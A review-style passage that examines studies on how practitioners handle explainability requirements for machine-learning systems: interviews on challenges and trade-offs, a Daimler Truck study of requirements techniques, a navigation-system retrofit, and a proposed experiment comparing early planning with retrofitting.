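Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 people who build machine-learning systems about what they do in practice. They came from 11 companies, of which nine were German, one Swiss and one Nigerian. Nine of the interviewees worked for suppliers of AI systems, four in the automotive industry and one in policymaking. Each interview lasted 35 to 55 minutes.

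| Topic | Interviewees who raised it (out of 14) |
|---|---|
| **Challenges** | |
| Communicating with non-technical people | 10 |
| Lack of standard approaches | 7 |
| Understanding black-box models | 6 |
| Balancing explainability with other qualities | 5 |
| Building trust | 5 |
| **Trade-offs** | |
| Security and privacy | 9 |
| Accuracy | 7 |
| Performance and resources | 6 |

The lack of standard approaches is also evident in the researchers' overview, which lists eight of the 14 practitioners as having no standard practice for explanations. Others used Shapley values, LIME, open-source tools or their own software. These techniques mostly served technical colleagues, and the study found no standard method for explaining models to end users. The most common challenge therefore lies in the stages that put the extracted information into a form people can use, which Gomes and colleagues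 say engineers tend to skip.

One practitioner described a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. A detailed explanation of why a claim looks suspicious would help fraudsters avoid suspicion, but an honest customer might need one, and the law might require it. The bank faced the same conflict over whether to disclose its exact limits.

Seven interviewees said that explainability reduces accuracy, and one said that "better explainability leads to poor results". They based this belief on experience, and the interviews didn't test it. On tabular data, explainable additive models are often nearly as accurate as boosted trees, so a team that assumes a large loss may never train the model that would show otherwise. A process that makes the team measure the difference would be useful for that alone.

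Habiba and colleagues also report that teams struggle with explanation needs that emerge after deployment, and call for ways to specify these needs beforehand. This supports early planning, but just before each interview, the researchers showed the participant slides about requirements engineering and its connection with explainable AI. Some participants may then have described their difficulties as requirements problems when they would otherwise have blamed the tools or the budget.

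The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts and referrals. The counts show how many people brought up a topic, so someone who didn't mention privacy may have been thinking of other things. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist in industry but weak evidence of how common they are. They also can't show whether a planned process solves these problems, because none of the practices the interviewees described amounts to one.

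### Nine techniques at Daimler Truck

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, the 2026 study at Daimler Truck, observed eight practitioners at work instead of asking them to recall it. The researchers recorded them thinking aloud as they wrote requirements for explaining Active Side Guard Assist, a safety feature that monitors the area beside a truck.

The study had three steps, with three established techniques in each, so only two or three people tried any one technique:

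| Step | Techniques | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews, brainstorming, task analysis | People meant different things by "explanation"; brainstorming drifted towards familiar topics such as performance; in task analysis, it was hard to see where explanations belonged in the work |
| Specification | Structured sentences, use case diagrams, softgoal graphs | Sentences mixed explainability with fairness and accountability; diagrams left things out; graphs were hard to manage without a stable picture of the system |
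| Validation | Structured feedback, walkthroughs, compliance checks | Vague requirements gave people nothing to measure; legal terms were too abstract |

After elicitation, the researchers and participants merged the results into a single document, which the next groups worked from. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* concludes that vagueness at the start carried through to the end. Suppose, for example, that a group writes "The driver should understand why the truck braked" without agreeing on what counts as understanding. The next group can improve the grammar but can't add a test, and the last group can only discuss whether the sentence is clear. Much of the validation at Daimler Truck did concern wording rather than whether an explanation would help anyone.

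This account is plausible and fits the bank's experience with "The decision should be transparent", but the study can't establish that vague elicitation caused the later trouble. Everyone worked from the same merged document, so there was no comparison group that started from precise requirements. No one wrote requirements for another quality, such as security, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to explanations. The participants also filled in sheets for recording challenges, which made them likely to find some.

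The participants were engineers and researchers, and no truck drivers or lawyers took part. If a driver had described what it is like when the truck brakes unexpectedly, the participants might have disagreed less about what an explanation should achieve.

A difference in tasks may explain why use case diagrams did poorly at Daimler Truck, while employees who read use case tables in the study by Burgath and colleagues named about twelve explanation needs each. The engineers at Daimler Truck had to express a finished requirement in a diagram, whereas the employees marked the steps where they would want an explanation. A team might therefore use step-by-step descriptions to find needs and plain sentences with a test to record them.

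Because all nine techniques are general, the study mainly shows what happens when a company applies its usual methods to explanations. This suggests that companies need better guidance, but it doesn't show which of the five processes a company should adopt or whether any of them would have prevented the vagueness. The results are preliminary and concern a document, since no one built or tested the explanations. The researchers plan to develop a framework of their own and discuss it with the same practitioners.

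### Explanations added to a navigation system

*Requirements on Explanations*, by Chazette, Klös and colleagues, comes closest to a trial on a real product. They expanded the three-phase reference model into a quality framework that connects a project's circumstances with the characteristics of explanations and with methods for evaluating them. One of the researchers worked at Graphmasters, a navigation company. The team used the framework to add explanations to an existing navigation system. In an experiment, the explanations increased how often people used the system, how well they accepted it and how satisfied they were.

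These results are stronger evidence than a questionnaire about a process, because they concern explanations that people received. But they show the value of the explanations, not necessarily of the framework. Showing that the framework helped would require comparing them with explanations from an equally skilled team that worked without it. Acceptance and satisfaction are also poor measures of understanding.

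The navigation system already existed before explanations were added, so the experiment is a successful case of retrofitting. It is evidence against the claim that explanations have to be part of a system from the beginning, but not against the more careful claim that some explanations become impossible later. A navigation system can still look up the traffic jam that made it change the route, unlike a bank that has deleted an applicant's credit report.

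How well a process works may also depend on the type of software. In presenting their reference model, Chazette and colleagues note that developers can usually make conventional software explainable by adapting its code, while a trained AI model often needs an additional system to explain it. A process that succeeded with a navigation system may therefore not work for a neural network that approves loans.

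### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares early planning with retrofitting on the same system. Swartout came closest in 1983, when he printed the rebuilt Digitalis Therapy Advisor's explanations beside those of the original. But he designed the new version knowing how the old one had failed, an advantage that a team planning its first version doesn't have.

A fair test of planning explanations early could have ten teams build a loan model from the same data with the same total budget. Five would plan the model's explanations from the first day, and the other five would learn only after launch that they had to provide any. All ten would then answer the same 20 questions from applicants, loan officers and a regulator. The planning teams should have been able to foresee only about half of these questions, because planners may not always guess correctly. The researchers would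 compare how many questions each team answered correctly, how accurate its model was and how many hours it spent, including hours on explanations that nobody requested.

Such an experiment would be expensive, which may be why none of the studies above includes one. A bank can get a rougher answer from its own files. Suppose it received 400 complaints about refusals last year, couldn't answer 30 of them because a record was missing, and spent six extra hours on each of another 50 because staff had to reconstruct what had happened. The bank can compare those 300 hours with the cost of better logging, and use the 30 unanswered complaints to decide which records to start with. The count will be too low if some applicants had questions but never complained.
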